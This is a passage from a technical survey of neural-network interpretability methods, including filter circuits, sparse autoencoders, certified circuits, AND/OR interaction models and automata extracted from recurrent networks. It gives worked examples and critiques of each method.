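| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.93 | 19.03 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.88 | 15.01 |

The filters in the circuits clearly matter. But the search starts from filters that respond unusually strongly to the image, and removing strongly active filters would probably do more damage than removing random ones even if all the edges were wrong. A fairer comparison would remove equally active filters from outside the circuits. The experiment also doesn't show that the circuits are sufficient, because it never removes everything else.

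Kwon and colleagues tested the edges separately in the last block of ResNet-50. Removing the highest-scoring edges first reduced performance, and adding them first restored it. An earlier automatic method by Rajaram and colleagues scores connections by multiplying activations by gradients. It gave slightly steeper curves but produces a single circuit for all the concepts. In a study with 33 participants, more than 90% found the connections appropriate, which is unsurprising because the semantic score selects filters with overlapping top images.

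In the most convincing example, ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Silencing a circuit whose images resembled soccer balls raised the score for "schipperke", which is direct evidence that the circuit contributed to the mistake.

### Correlations between named concepts

*ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) builds a graph whose nodes are already named, because each one pairs a filter with a concept from a fixed list. To identify the concepts a filter represents, the method generates a picture of the pattern the filter has learned, overlays it on an input image and passes the result through the network. An attention module trained with the network then scores every concept on the list.

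For two filters in adjacent layers, they take concept $i$ at the first and concept $j$ at the second and calculate the rank correlation of the two scores across many images. Its absolute value is $P_{ij}$. Dividing by the row total gives the concept transition matrix:

$$T_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} + \epsilon}{\sum_k (P_{ik} + \epsilon)}$$

where ε is a tiny constant. Correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 become transition probabilities of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. So do correlations of 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03, which means that a row of the matrix can look just as informative when all its relationships are weak. Taking absolute values also gives a concept that suppresses another the same score as one that promotes it.

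Despite the name, this calculation does not measure a flow from one filter to the next. Two concept scores can rise together because both depend on the same input image. The edges are therefore more like those of the explanatory graph than those of the other two methods, but they are based on correlated concept scores instead of steady distances.

Mu and colleagues did later intervene on the network, setting the weight between two filters to zero wherever they had found a pathway. They tested a three-layer network that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even, and a five-layer network that sorts animals into carnivores and herbivores. On digits, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, after they removed nearly 30% of the connections. It was still around 60% after they removed almost 95% of the connections without pathways. This is good evidence that the pathways correspond to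 important weights in the digit network.

The animal results are harder to interpret. Removing pathways eventually reduced accuracy to 40%. Mu and colleagues see this as a sign of disrupted reasoning because it is worse than guessing, but the two classes are split 60 to 40, so a broken network that always gave the less common answer would also score 40%.

### Splitting mixed filters

Circuits made of whole filters can mix concepts. If one filter responds to both dogs and violins, a circuit for dogs that includes it also contains part of the circuit for violins. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) separates the two uses by examining the layer below. It takes the images that activate a filter most and calculates how much each filter in the layer below contributed to each response. It then groups these contributions with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and treats each group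 as a "virtual" filter. The method does not change the network, but its user must choose the number of groups in advance.

The method that Hesse and colleagues used on the clock-and-cauliflower channel changes the weights, but it needs class labels and a fixed number of groups. DUNE, by Bağcı and colleagues, needs neither. It uses a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of groups, then divides the incoming weights among the resulting subunits. If an input mainly serves one group, that group's subunit gets the whole weight, but if it serves all groups about equally, the subunits share the weight.

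Suppose a unit has weights of 2, 1 and 3 on inputs A, B and C. It responds to dogs through A and B, and to violins through B and C.

| | A | B | C | Output for inputs 1, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Dog subunit | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Violin subunit | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |

Any other division of the weights, even a random one, would also sum to the originals. Exact agreement with the network therefore shows only that the rewriting preserved its function, and claims about what the subunits mean need other evidence.

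In an experiment on image captions, Bağcı and colleagues suppressed the subunits most responsible for a concept, such as a cake, and checked whether the caption still mentioned it. At several removal rates, captions still mentioned more of the other objects than when the researchers suppressed the original units or the features of four sparse autoencoders. So far they have applied the method only to linear layers and to convolutions that process one position at a time, not to the larger filters in a network like VGG-16.

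### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder abandons the network's own units and looks for new directions in the activation space. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $e$ into a longer list of feature values $z$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}(e - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{dec}\, z + b_{pre}$$

Training makes $\hat{e}$ close to $e$ while keeping most of the values in $z$ at or near zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a learned direction, so the decoder approximates the activation as a weighted sum of a few of these directions.

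Three features can share two channels, for example with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation (−1, 1.73) is nonzero in both channels. An encoder that takes its dot product with each direction gets −1, 2 and −1, then replaces negative values with zero to give $z$ = (0, 2, 0). Twice the second direction restores the original activation, up to rounding, so only one feature was present.

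Bağcı and colleagues compared several autoencoders on real activations from DINOv2, a vision transformer (a network that divides an image into patches and exchanges information between them). Coherence measures the similarity among the images that activate a feature most strongly, and label fit measures how well a single concept name predicts the feature's activations. Higher scores are better for both measures.

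| Method | Coherence | Label fit | ImageNet accuracy | Variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| Basic autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| JumpReLU | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3% | 99.97% |
| TopK | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2% | 88.6% |
| Matching pursuit | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% | 100% |

TopK keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, and matching pursuit picks features one at a time to explain what remains of the activation. Both gave much clearer features than the original units, with a modest loss of accuracy. The basic and JumpReLU versions had lower coherence than the original units. DUNE had the best scores on both measures, although a panel of AI judges ranked its features second to those of Semi-NMF, a linear method that reproduced only 57% of the variance.

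A second study casts doubt on such rankings. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained three types of autoencoder on three vision transformers and three image collections, then scored each feature by how well a language model could explain it. A captioning model described each cell of a 4 × 4 grid laid over the images. The language model read the captions and activations for five images that strongly activated the feature, guessed what the feature represents, and used that guess to predict the feature's activations on ten other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

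The autoencoders reproduced 89% to 99% of the variance, but their average scores ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. Matching pursuit did well again. TopK scored below the basic autoencoder in all nine comparisons, the reverse of their ranking on DINOv2 in the other study. The two studies used different training settings, and Chiaburu and colleagues' basic autoencoder was hardly sparse, with about half its features active at once. Chiaburu and colleagues also found that the language-model score did not correlate with a standard measure of how similar a feature's images are.

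A low score may be partly due to the captions, because a short description of a small square leaves out much of what is in it. The check against human judgement covered only two features and 14 usable images. The model's scores and people's scores correlated at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

Retraining can also change the features. Barez and colleagues list this among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicated features and features that never activate. On DINOv2, repeated runs of DUNE on the same data gave subunits with an average similarity of 92%, compared with 87% for an autoencoder designed to be stable.

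### Certified Circuits

Swapping a few example images for equally good ones can change which filters a method selects for a circuit. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure that limits this dependence and works with any circuit-finding method. For image classifiers, they applied it to a method that scores each filter's relevance to a class and keeps the top-scoring fraction in each layer.

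The procedure starts with a concept dataset, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles. It deletes each photograph with probability $p_{del}$, finds a circuit from those that remain, and repeats this 1,000 times with new random deletions. Each run is a vote on every filter. Let $p_u$ be the probability that a run includes filter $u$, and let τ be a threshold of at least 0.5. There are three outcomes:

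- **In**, if $p_u > \tau$.
- **Out**, if $1 - p_u > \tau$.
- **Abstain**, otherwise.

The certified circuit contains only the filters that are in. Because 1,000 runs give only an estimate of $p_u$, the procedure also requires strong statistical evidence that the threshold has been passed, with a correction for testing thousands of filters at once. The results for a crocodile circuit with τ = 0.95 might look like this:

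| Filter responds to | Votes for inclusion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Teeth | 990 | In |
| Scales | 960 | Abstain |
| Birds | 700 | Abstain |
| Clocks | 10 | Out |

The scales filter has more than 95% of the votes, but a filter with a true probability of 0.95 could easily get 960 votes by chance.

The certified radius is the number of changes to the dataset that the guarantee covers, where a change adds, removes or replaces one photograph:

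$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{del}} \right\rfloor$$

The formula follows from a short argument. Suppose someone changes $r$ photographs. With probability $p_{del}^r$, a run deletes all the affected ones, and then the change makes no difference to it. The change can therefore shift the vote share by at most $1 - p_{del}^r$. A share above τ will stay above one half if

$$\tau - (1 - p_{del}^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad\text{or}\quad p_{del}^r \ge 1.5 - \tau$$

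Taking logarithms gives the radius. For images, Anani and colleagues used τ = 0.95 and $p_{del}$ = 0.6, so

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log 0.55}{\log 0.6} \right\rfloor = \lfloor 1.17 \rfloor = 1$$

One change can move the vote share by at most 0.4, from 0.95 to 0.55, which is still a majority. Two changes could move it by 0.64, enough to lose the majority. Raising $p_{del}$ to 0.99 increases the radius to 59, but each run would then keep an average of only 0.5 photographs out of 50. With 1,000 photographs per class, circuits with a radius of 59 were more accurate than ordinary ones on all five image collections.

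The theorem is slightly stronger than its proof supports. Under the theorem, a filter certified as part of the circuit will remain in it after the change, but the proof establishes only that the filter will keep a majority. A filter whose share falls from 0.96 to 0.60 would become an abstention. Abstained filters have no guarantee, so one could also enter the circuit after a change.

To test a circuit, Anani and colleagues set all the other filters to zero and measured how often the network still gave the right answer. They found the circuits on ordinary ImageNet photographs and also tested them on three kinds of shifted images: OOD-CV, with unusual settings, poses and weather; ImageNet-A, with natural photographs that fool classifiers; and ImageNet-C, with blurred photographs. These are the results for ResNet-101, with each type of circuit at its most accurate size:

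| Images | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Filters kept, ordinary → certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% → 34% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% → 27% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% → 34% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% → 42% |

On ImageNet-A, certified circuits were 56% more accurate in relative terms than ordinary ones. Under distribution shift, they used up to 41% fewer filters, with the largest reduction on ImageNet-C and a fifth collection. Averaging over many runs explains only part of the improvement, because a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs did clearly worse. The gains depend on the network and on how the underlying method scores filters. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the peak accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about 2 percentage points. When Anani and colleagues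 ranked ResNet-101's filters by activation instead of relevance, certified circuits reached only 36% accuracy on ImageNet-A, compared with 20% for ordinary ones.

A fragment of a network can score 94% where the whole network scores 7%, but each class has its own circuit, which is tested only on images of that class. A crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would get a perfect score. Anani and colleagues attribute the gains to removing filters for misleading cues, and their pictures offer some support. For digital watches, the certified filters respond to watch faces, while many of the abstaining ones respond to hands and wrists. Testing each circuit on other classes as well would show how much of the gain comes from a bias towards one answer.

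The certificate guarantees that the circuit is stable, but not that it is correct. If every crocodile photograph in the dataset shows water, a filter that detects water could win nearly every vote and be certified as part of the crocodile circuit. Even a method that ignored the photographs and always returned the same filters would pass, because its votes would be unanimous.

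## Models of a prediction as a sum of AND and OR interactions

Circuits explain a prediction by tracing it through a network's units. After its work on part graphs, Quanshi Zhang's group, by then at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, began explaining predictions from inputs and outputs instead. The group hides parts of an input, records how the output changes, and rewrites the output as a sum of effects that depend on which parts are visible together. It has applied this method to image classifiers, language models and, in early work, LSTM recurrent networks.

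Scores for single words can mislead when the meaning depends on a combination of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score one word at a time rate "never" and "fails" as positive, although the two words are positive only together.

### Effects from masked inputs

The method divides one input into $n$ variables, such as ten words or ten image patches. Masking a variable means replacing it with a neutral baseline, such as an average colour or a special token. The researchers run the network on all $2^n$ combinations of masked and visible variables. Let $v(x_T)$ be the network's scalar output when only the variables in the set $T$ are visible. This is usually the log odds of the correct answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the network's probability for that answer.

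An AND interaction is a set $S$ of variables whose effect counts only when all of them are visible. Its size is the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_T)$$

The alternating signs subtract whatever the smaller subsets already account for. One of the group's examples is "green hand", an idiom for a beginner. Suppose the log odds of the meaning "beginner" are 0 with both words masked, 1 with only "green" visible, 1 with only "hand" visible and 3 with both. Each word alone has an effect of 1, and the pair has a joint effect of 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1.

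Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* that the Shapley value, a widely used score for single variables, divides each of these effects equally among the variables involved. Each word would get 1.5, and the joint effect would no longer be visible.

The joint effect also depends on the scale of the output. Log odds of 0, 1, 1 and 3 correspond to probabilities of 0.50, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.95. On the probability scale, the same formula gives a joint effect of about −0.01, so the interaction almost disappears.

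### Why the sum always matches

The group's universal matching theorem states that the effects add up to the network's output on every masked version of the input:

$$v(x_T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} I(S) \quad \text{for all } 2^n \text{ sets } T$$

In the example, the output with both words visible is 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, where the 0 is the output with everything masked. The proof substitutes the definition of $I(S)$ into the sum. The output for each proper subset of $T$ then appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign, so only $v(x_T)$ remains. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) also proves that no other choice of AND effects matches all the outputs.

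Neither proof uses any property of neural networks. The theorem would also hold for 1,024 random numbers assigned to the masked versions of a ten-word sentence, so exact matching is no evidence that a network computes with these interactions. Li and Zhang (2023) raised this objection themselves in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, warning that the effects might be "just a mathematical transformation" of the output. The claim that interactions describe the network's reasoning has to rest on findings that could have turned out otherwise, namely that only a few effects are large and that the same ones recur in other inputs and other networks.

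### OR interactions and the choice of split

AND effects describe some simple rules inefficiently. Suppose a network recognises sky whenever at least one of ten patches is blue. Expressing this rule with AND effects alone takes all 1,023 non-empty sets of patches, with effects alternating between 1 and −1. The group therefore added OR interactions, which contribute when at least one variable in the set is visible.

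To use both kinds, they split the output into two parts, $v = v_{\text{and}} + v_{\text{or}}$, and calculate AND effects from the first and OR effects from the second:

$$I_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v_{\text{or}}(x_{N \setminus T})$$

Here $N$ is the set of all variables, so $N \setminus T$ contains every variable outside $T$. Universal matching holds for any split, so the effects are no longer unique. The researchers choose the split that minimises the total size of the effects, assuming that the simplest explanation is usually the most faithful.

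That rule does not always give a single answer. The four outputs for "green hand" have at least three exact descriptions:

| Description | "green" | "hand" | Both (AND) | Either (OR) | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND only | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 3 |
| OR only | 2 | 2 | – | −1 | 5 |
| AND and OR | – | – | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In the first description, each word contributes separately and the pair adds something extra. In the last, neither word has a separate effect. Seeing at least one of them adds 1, and seeing both adds another 2. Both descriptions, and any weighted average of them, have the same total size, so the rule does not determine which one to use.

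Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* that this ambiguity is serious in practice. They extracted interactions twice from the language model BERT for the same sentence, changing only the starting values of the search. Just 21% of the 100 largest interactions appeared in both results. Chen and colleagues, who include Quanshi Zhang, concluded that universal matching is not "the ultimate guarantee" of faithfulness.

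One remedy is to analyse several networks trained for the same task and search for splits that reveal interactions they share. This gives more consistent results, but it tends to miss an odd shortcut that only one network uses, even though the shortcut is part of how that network makes its predictions. Agreement between the networks is also weaker evidence because the search was designed to produce it.

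### When few effects are large

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, offer an explanation of why most effects should be small. Let $\bar v^{(k)}$ be the average output over all masked versions with exactly $k$ visible variables. They assume two things:

- **Monotonicity:** $\bar v^{(k)}$ rises as $k$ increases, so the network becomes more confident, on average, as it sees more of the input.
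- **Smoothness:** the rise has no sudden jumps, in the sense that $|\bar v^{(k+2)} - 2\bar v^{(k+1)} + \bar v^{(k)}| \le C/n$ for some constant $C$.

From these averages they derive a limit on the number of effects larger than a tolerance ε:

$$U = \frac{M}{\eta\,\epsilon}$$

To find $M$, they add up the effects of all sets of the same size, take the absolute values of these sums, and calculate the smallest total that could reproduce the averages. η is the share of the total effect size that remains after positive and negative effects of sets of the same size cancel. For example, $M = 1$, η = 0.25 and ε = 0.02 give a limit of 200.

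The two criteria constrain only the averages, so they cannot guarantee sparsity by themselves. If the outputs contained irregular noise that averaged zero among inputs with the same number of visible variables, the averages would still be monotonic and smooth, but most effects could be large. η would then be very small, which would make the limit useless. Zhang and colleagues measured η rather than deriving it from the criteria, and found averages of 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for convolutional networks. Calculating η requires the interactions themselves, so the explanation partly depends on having already observed that they are well behaved.

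Monotonicity is not necessary for sparsity either. Ren and colleagues, who worked with an earlier set of three conditions, tested three language models on 1,000 sentences with ten variables each. Monotonicity held for 84.5% to 89.9% of the sentences, depending on the model. Sentences where it held had an average of 29 to 51 sizeable interactions out of 1,024. Sentences where it failed had 43 to 80, which is still a small share.

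Ren and colleagues also list several tasks where interactions are not sparse, including parity. For a string of ten 1s, let masking change a digit to 0, and let the output be 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. The AND effect of a non-empty set of $m$ digits is then $(-1)^{m+1}\,2^{m-1}$. All 1,023 non-empty sets have a nonzero effect, and the largest in magnitude is −512, yet an automaton needs only two states to compute parity. Ren and colleagues argue that parity is not typical of classification because it has no patterns to detect. That is reasonable for photographs of animals, but recurrent networks often have to track this kind of information.

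Parity also shows that sparsity depends on the building blocks. Kang and colleagues write the output as a sum of Fourier terms, whose signs depend on whether the number of visible variables in a set is odd or even. In that form, the parity function above has only two terms. *ProxySPEX* (2025) gives formulas for converting between the two sets of building blocks, so both contain the same information. A network whose output is sparse in AND and OR effects may therefore have other descriptions that are equally compact.

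### How sparse trained networks are

Zhang and colleagues measured sparsity in VGG-16, three residual networks, language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and PointNet, which classifies objects from clouds of 3D points. They used ten variables for images and text, which allows about 2,048 AND and OR effects, and nine for PointNet, which allows about half as many. The average number of sizeable effects per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models and did not vary systematically with model size.

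They kept the 100 largest effects for each input and compared their sum with the network's output on every masked version. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.997, where 1 is perfect. This is a real finding, since 100 effects chosen from 2,048 would not fit 1,024 random numbers nearly as well. But the researchers used all 1,024 outputs to extract the effects, so the result measures how well the outputs can be compressed rather than how well the sum predicts outputs not used to build it. It also does not show how much of the fit depends on combinations of patches. If a network mostly added up evidence from separate patches, ten single-patch effects would account for most of the variation.

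### Whether the same interactions recur

Finding the same effects in different pictures would suggest that they are more than an arbitrary rewriting of each output. Zhang and colleagues tested for this on 50 photographs of faces with glasses from the CelebA collection and 100 motorbikes from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D objects. They divided each example by hand into nine corresponding parts, such as eyes and nose or seat and front wheel. For each network, they compiled a dictionary of the 100 interactions that were most often large. The dictionary covered an average of 83.0% of the large interactions in a face and 68.7% of those in a motorbike.

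A random selection of 100 interactions would cover only about 10%, so the interactions clearly recur. However, nine parts allow only nine single-part effects and 36 pairs, each with a possible AND and OR effect. All 81 of these effects fit in a dictionary of 100, so if most large interactions involve one or two parts, the dictionary could cover them even if every face used a different selection.

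Li and Zhang had earlier made a stronger comparison between networks trained for the same task. When they counted effects down to a low threshold, about half of one network's large interactions were also large in the other. The share rose to about 95% for the largest interactions, but was usually below 5% for randomly chosen sets of the same size. They also measured how consistently an interaction pushes different examples of a category in the same direction. Average agreement was above 80%, where the lowest possible value is 50%.

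Interactions recurred less often when the researchers gave training examples random labels or added noise to the inputs. When they coloured all birds blue and all backgrounds red, networks relied much less on combinations of patches, because colour alone was enough. Universal matching held in every case, even when the interactions had no consistent meaning.

Interactions recur less consistently in language models when the wording of a prompt changes slightly. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) made trivial changes to the template around unchanged multiple-choice questions, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". They counted an interaction as stable if it kept its sign and changed by less than a factor of two. In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the large interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed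 the same. For one question about which animal does not lay eggs, the effect of the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, while that of the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06.

Qin and colleagues interpret this as hidden instability in the models, but some of it may come from the method. They also split the output between AND and OR effects, and Chen and colleagues found that repeating such a split on an unchanged sentence could produce mostly different interactions. Extracting interactions several times from the same prompt would show how much of the variation comes from the wording.

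### Interactions and generalisation

The group also uses interactions to study why networks perform worse on new data than on their training data. Zhang and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks on separate halves of an image collection. They called an interaction generalisable if it was large in both networks and had the same sign. By this measure, over 70% of the total size of single-patch effects was generalisable, compared with only about a third of the total for sets of six patches. Part of this difference is expected, because ten patches form only ten single-patch sets but 210 sets of six, which makes chance agreement much more likely for single patches.

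Training first strengthens simple interactions and weakens complex ones, and later the complex ones return. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, found that the interactions added during overfitting, when a network starts to fit peculiarities of its training data, mostly involve a medium number of variables. They note that random noise produces a similar pattern. With ten variables, independent noise in the outputs would give the greatest total effect to sets of six, because there are many such sets and each effect combines 64 noisy outputs. The finding may therefore mean only that an overfitted network's output varies irregularly as parts of the input are removed.

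He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, go further and call the learning of non-generalisable interactions the "direct cause" of the gap between training and test losses. But the loss depends on the output, which equals the sum of the interaction effects, so any change in the loss must appear as a change in those effects, whatever caused it.

The same caution applies to pruning, which removes parameters from a trained network. In *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pruned two image classifiers step by step. The classifiers first lost mainly interactions of four or more variables, and their accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy fell sharply once simpler interactions began to disappear. About half of the complex interactions had positive effects and half had negative ones, so losing them together changed the sum little. A large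 fall in the correct answer's score therefore had to come mostly from losing simple interactions. The study did observe that pruning removes complex interactions first, but the link to accuracy follows largely from this cancellation.

### The baseline, the variables and the cost

Masking replaces a variable with a baseline value meant to remove its information, and the measured interactions depend on that value. If a different baseline raised the output for each single word in "green hand" from 1 to 1.5 and left the other two outputs unchanged, the joint effect would fall from 1 to 0. The distinction between AND and OR also depends on the baseline. Chen and colleagues observe that an OR interaction becomes an AND interaction if the baseline is treated as the presence of a variable and the original value as its absence. According to Ren and colleagues, the group has used sparsity to choose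 the best baseline. This gives a principled choice, but the resulting sparsity cannot then be cited as independent evidence.

The interactions depend just as much on the choice of variables. For images, Zhang and colleagues divided an early feature map into a 5 × 5 grid and masked only the ten blocks with the strongest average response. The interactions therefore describe those ten blocks when the other fifteen are visible. For text, the researchers chose meaningful phrases by hand, which makes the results easier to read but means that part of the structure comes from their choices.

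They limited the number of variables because each additional one doubles the number of outputs required. Ten variables require 1,024 outputs, and all 25 blocks would require over 33 million for a single image. *Learning to Understand* (2024) shows that far fewer outputs are enough, in theory, when the AND effects are sparse and involve few variables. However, Kang and colleagues report that the algorithm fails in practice because AND effects amplify noise. The effect of a ten-variable set is calculated by adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, so independent errors of about 0.01 in each would typically produce an error of 0.32. A Fourier term averages the outputs, which would reduce the error to about 0.0003.

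Kang and colleagues searched for Fourier terms and could handle about 1,000 variables. In tests on 10,000 random masks per input, their sums reproduced the outputs of language models up to 20% better than methods that score each variable separately. Zhang's group deals with noise differently, either by estimating and removing small errors in the output or by allowing a small mismatch when fitting the effects. This helps with noise but does not reduce the number of outputs they need.

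### Interactions without a location

Zhang and colleagues attribute interactions to the entire network rather than to particular neurons or circuits. They argue that interactions may be more fundamental than neurons because they recur across inputs and models, whereas individual neurons do not. But networks trained on the same task should often respond similarly when the same parts of an input are removed, even if they compute their answers differently. Recurrence across models may therefore reveal more about the task than about how any one network works.

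The explanatory graph located part patterns in particular filters but did not connect them to the class score, while the interaction model accounts for the score without locating anything. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AND and OR interactions are not the only way to represent a network's inference and are not fully equivalent to the function the network computes. Li and Zhang list distinguishing memorisation from reasoning among the problems not yet solved using interactions.

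Suppose a classifier has a strong interaction between a horse's ear and its muzzle. A single filter might respond to both parts, or a late layer might combine two separate filters. Two networks that differed in this way would have identical interactions if their outputs on all masked images were the same, so someone who wanted to correct a mistake could not tell from the interactions which weights to change.

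One of the group's experiments connects interactions to a part of the network. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples*, found that during overfitting, complex interactions that largely cancel out appear on only a few training examples, and that the parameters of the lower layers mainly determine which examples these are. Networks with different lower-layer parameters had entirely different sets of such examples, even with the same architecture and training data and similar accuracy.

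## Finite automata from clusters of hidden states

Automata suit recurrent networks better than sums of interactions do because an automaton can handle tasks like parity with very few states. To derive an automaton from a trained network, researchers run the network on many strings, record its hidden states and cluster them. Each cluster becomes a state of the automaton, and the network's moves between clusters become the transitions.

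### Dividing the hidden space into equal cells

Omlin and Giles divided the range of each hidden unit into $q$ equal intervals, which cuts the hidden space into cells. Their method then searches the cells:

1. It begins in the cell that contains the network's initial hidden state.
2. It feeds the network each symbol of the alphabet and notes the cell in which the new hidden state falls. A cell that it has not reached before becomes a new state of the automaton.
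3. It continues in the same way from each new cell and stops when no symbol leads to another one.
4. It marks a cell as accepting if the network's output there is above 0.5. A standard algorithm then merges states that no further input could tell apart.

In the worked example, two hidden units with $q = 3$ give nine cells, and the search reaches six of them. After merging, the automaton accepts exactly the strings without three 0s in a row.

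Many hidden states can fall in one cell, and the same symbol may send them to different cells. Omlin and Giles follow only the first hidden state to reach each cell, so a transition in the automaton describes what the network did from that state and may not hold for the others in the cell.

Smaller cells reduce this problem, but a network with $N$ units has $q^N$ cells. With $q = 3$, eight units give 6,561 cells and fifty give about $7 \times 10^{23}$. Omlin and Giles could run the search because their networks had eight units and it visits only some of the cells. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss and colleagues (2017) tried the method on larger networks, the smallest of which had $2^{50}$ cells even with $q = 2$. The search had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata it had produced often had more than 60,000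 states and could process almost no strings of 1,000 symbols. They were often over 99% accurate on the strings they could process, but Weiss and colleagues warn that each hidden state may have had its own cell.

Omlin and Giles chose the smallest $q$ whose automaton classified every training string correctly. These are the average error rates for networks trained on 1,000 strings:

| Test strings | Network | Automaton with smallest $q$ | Other automata that fit the training strings |
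|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 symbols | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 100 symbols | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
| 1,000 symbols | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |

Extraction with the coarsest cells recovered the grammar almost perfectly. With finer cells, the automata's error on the longest strings came close to the network's. Omlin and Giles suspected that larger automata overfit the training strings, but these automata might also have been reproducing the network's mistakes. Comparing the automata's outputs with the network's, string by string, would have distinguished the two explanations.

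### Clusters found by k-means

The k-means algorithm avoids the explosion because the user chooses the number of groups, $K$, regardless of the number of hidden units. The algorithm places $K$ centres among the recorded hidden states, assigns each state to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this approach on the Tomita grammars, a common benchmark of seven simple rules for strings of 0s and 1s. Grammar 4, for example, forbids three 0s in a row, and grammar 5 requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. For each grammar, they trained ten networks and extracted an automaton for every $K$ from 3 to 15. When a cluster and symbol led to more than one cluster, they kept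 the most frequent transition. They recovered a fully correct automaton in 75% of attempts on average, with rates from 50% for grammar 3 to 100% for grammar 1.

Many of the failures came from setting $K$ too low. If two hidden states that should lead to different next states share a cluster, the same cluster and symbol will sometimes lead to one and sometimes to the other. For grammar 3, the extracted automaton needed six states, so any $K$ below six was bound to fail.

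Sometimes the automaton was correct when its network was badly wrong. After 40 to 70 rounds of training on grammar 4, the networks classified all strings of up to 15 symbols correctly but got less than 1% of 200-symbol strings right. (The table with these figures is headed "errors", but the discussion treats them as accuracies.) The extracted automata got all the long strings right, so they agreed with their networks on less than 1% of them. The extraction therefore succeeded as a way to learn grammar 4, but the automata were almost entirely wrong as descriptions of what the networks do with long strings.

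Even incorrect automata could outperform the networks they were extracted from. Two networks with nine hidden units were perfect on short strings, while their automata scored 93% and 98%, but the automata did better on longer strings. Wang and colleagues explain that long random strings nearly always break the rules of these grammars, and that the faulty automata still rejected most of these strings.

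K-means also has limits when no small automaton fits the task. Weiss and colleagues applied it, with up to 100 clusters, to networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses, which no finite automaton can do at every depth of nesting. The best automata roughly followed the rule to a depth of three but accepted some unbalanced strings. For a network trained on simple email addresses, k-means produced an automaton that rejected every string.

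### Clusters without training

Hidden states can form clusters without any learning, as Kolen (1994) showed in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*. Extraction by clustering assumes instead that the clusters form because the network has learned the states of an automaton. Kolen gave a network with two hidden units random weights and ran it on strings from the Reber grammar, a small artificial grammar from psychology experiments. Its hidden states clustered by the last two symbols, which determine the current state in this grammar, so the clusters matched the grammar's states.

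According to Kolen, each step compresses the whole hidden space into a smaller region, with a different region for each symbol. The latest symbol determines the region, the symbol before it determines a smaller area within that region, and so on. Hidden states should therefore cluster by recent symbols in many recurrent networks.

According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), Casey proved in 1996 that a network which robustly learns a regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognise) must organise its hidden states to match the automaton. The 2026 paper still uses clusters of hidden states to build automata that produce output strings. Casey's theorem is compatible with Kolen's result because it does not imply that a network whose hidden states form clusters has learned the language.

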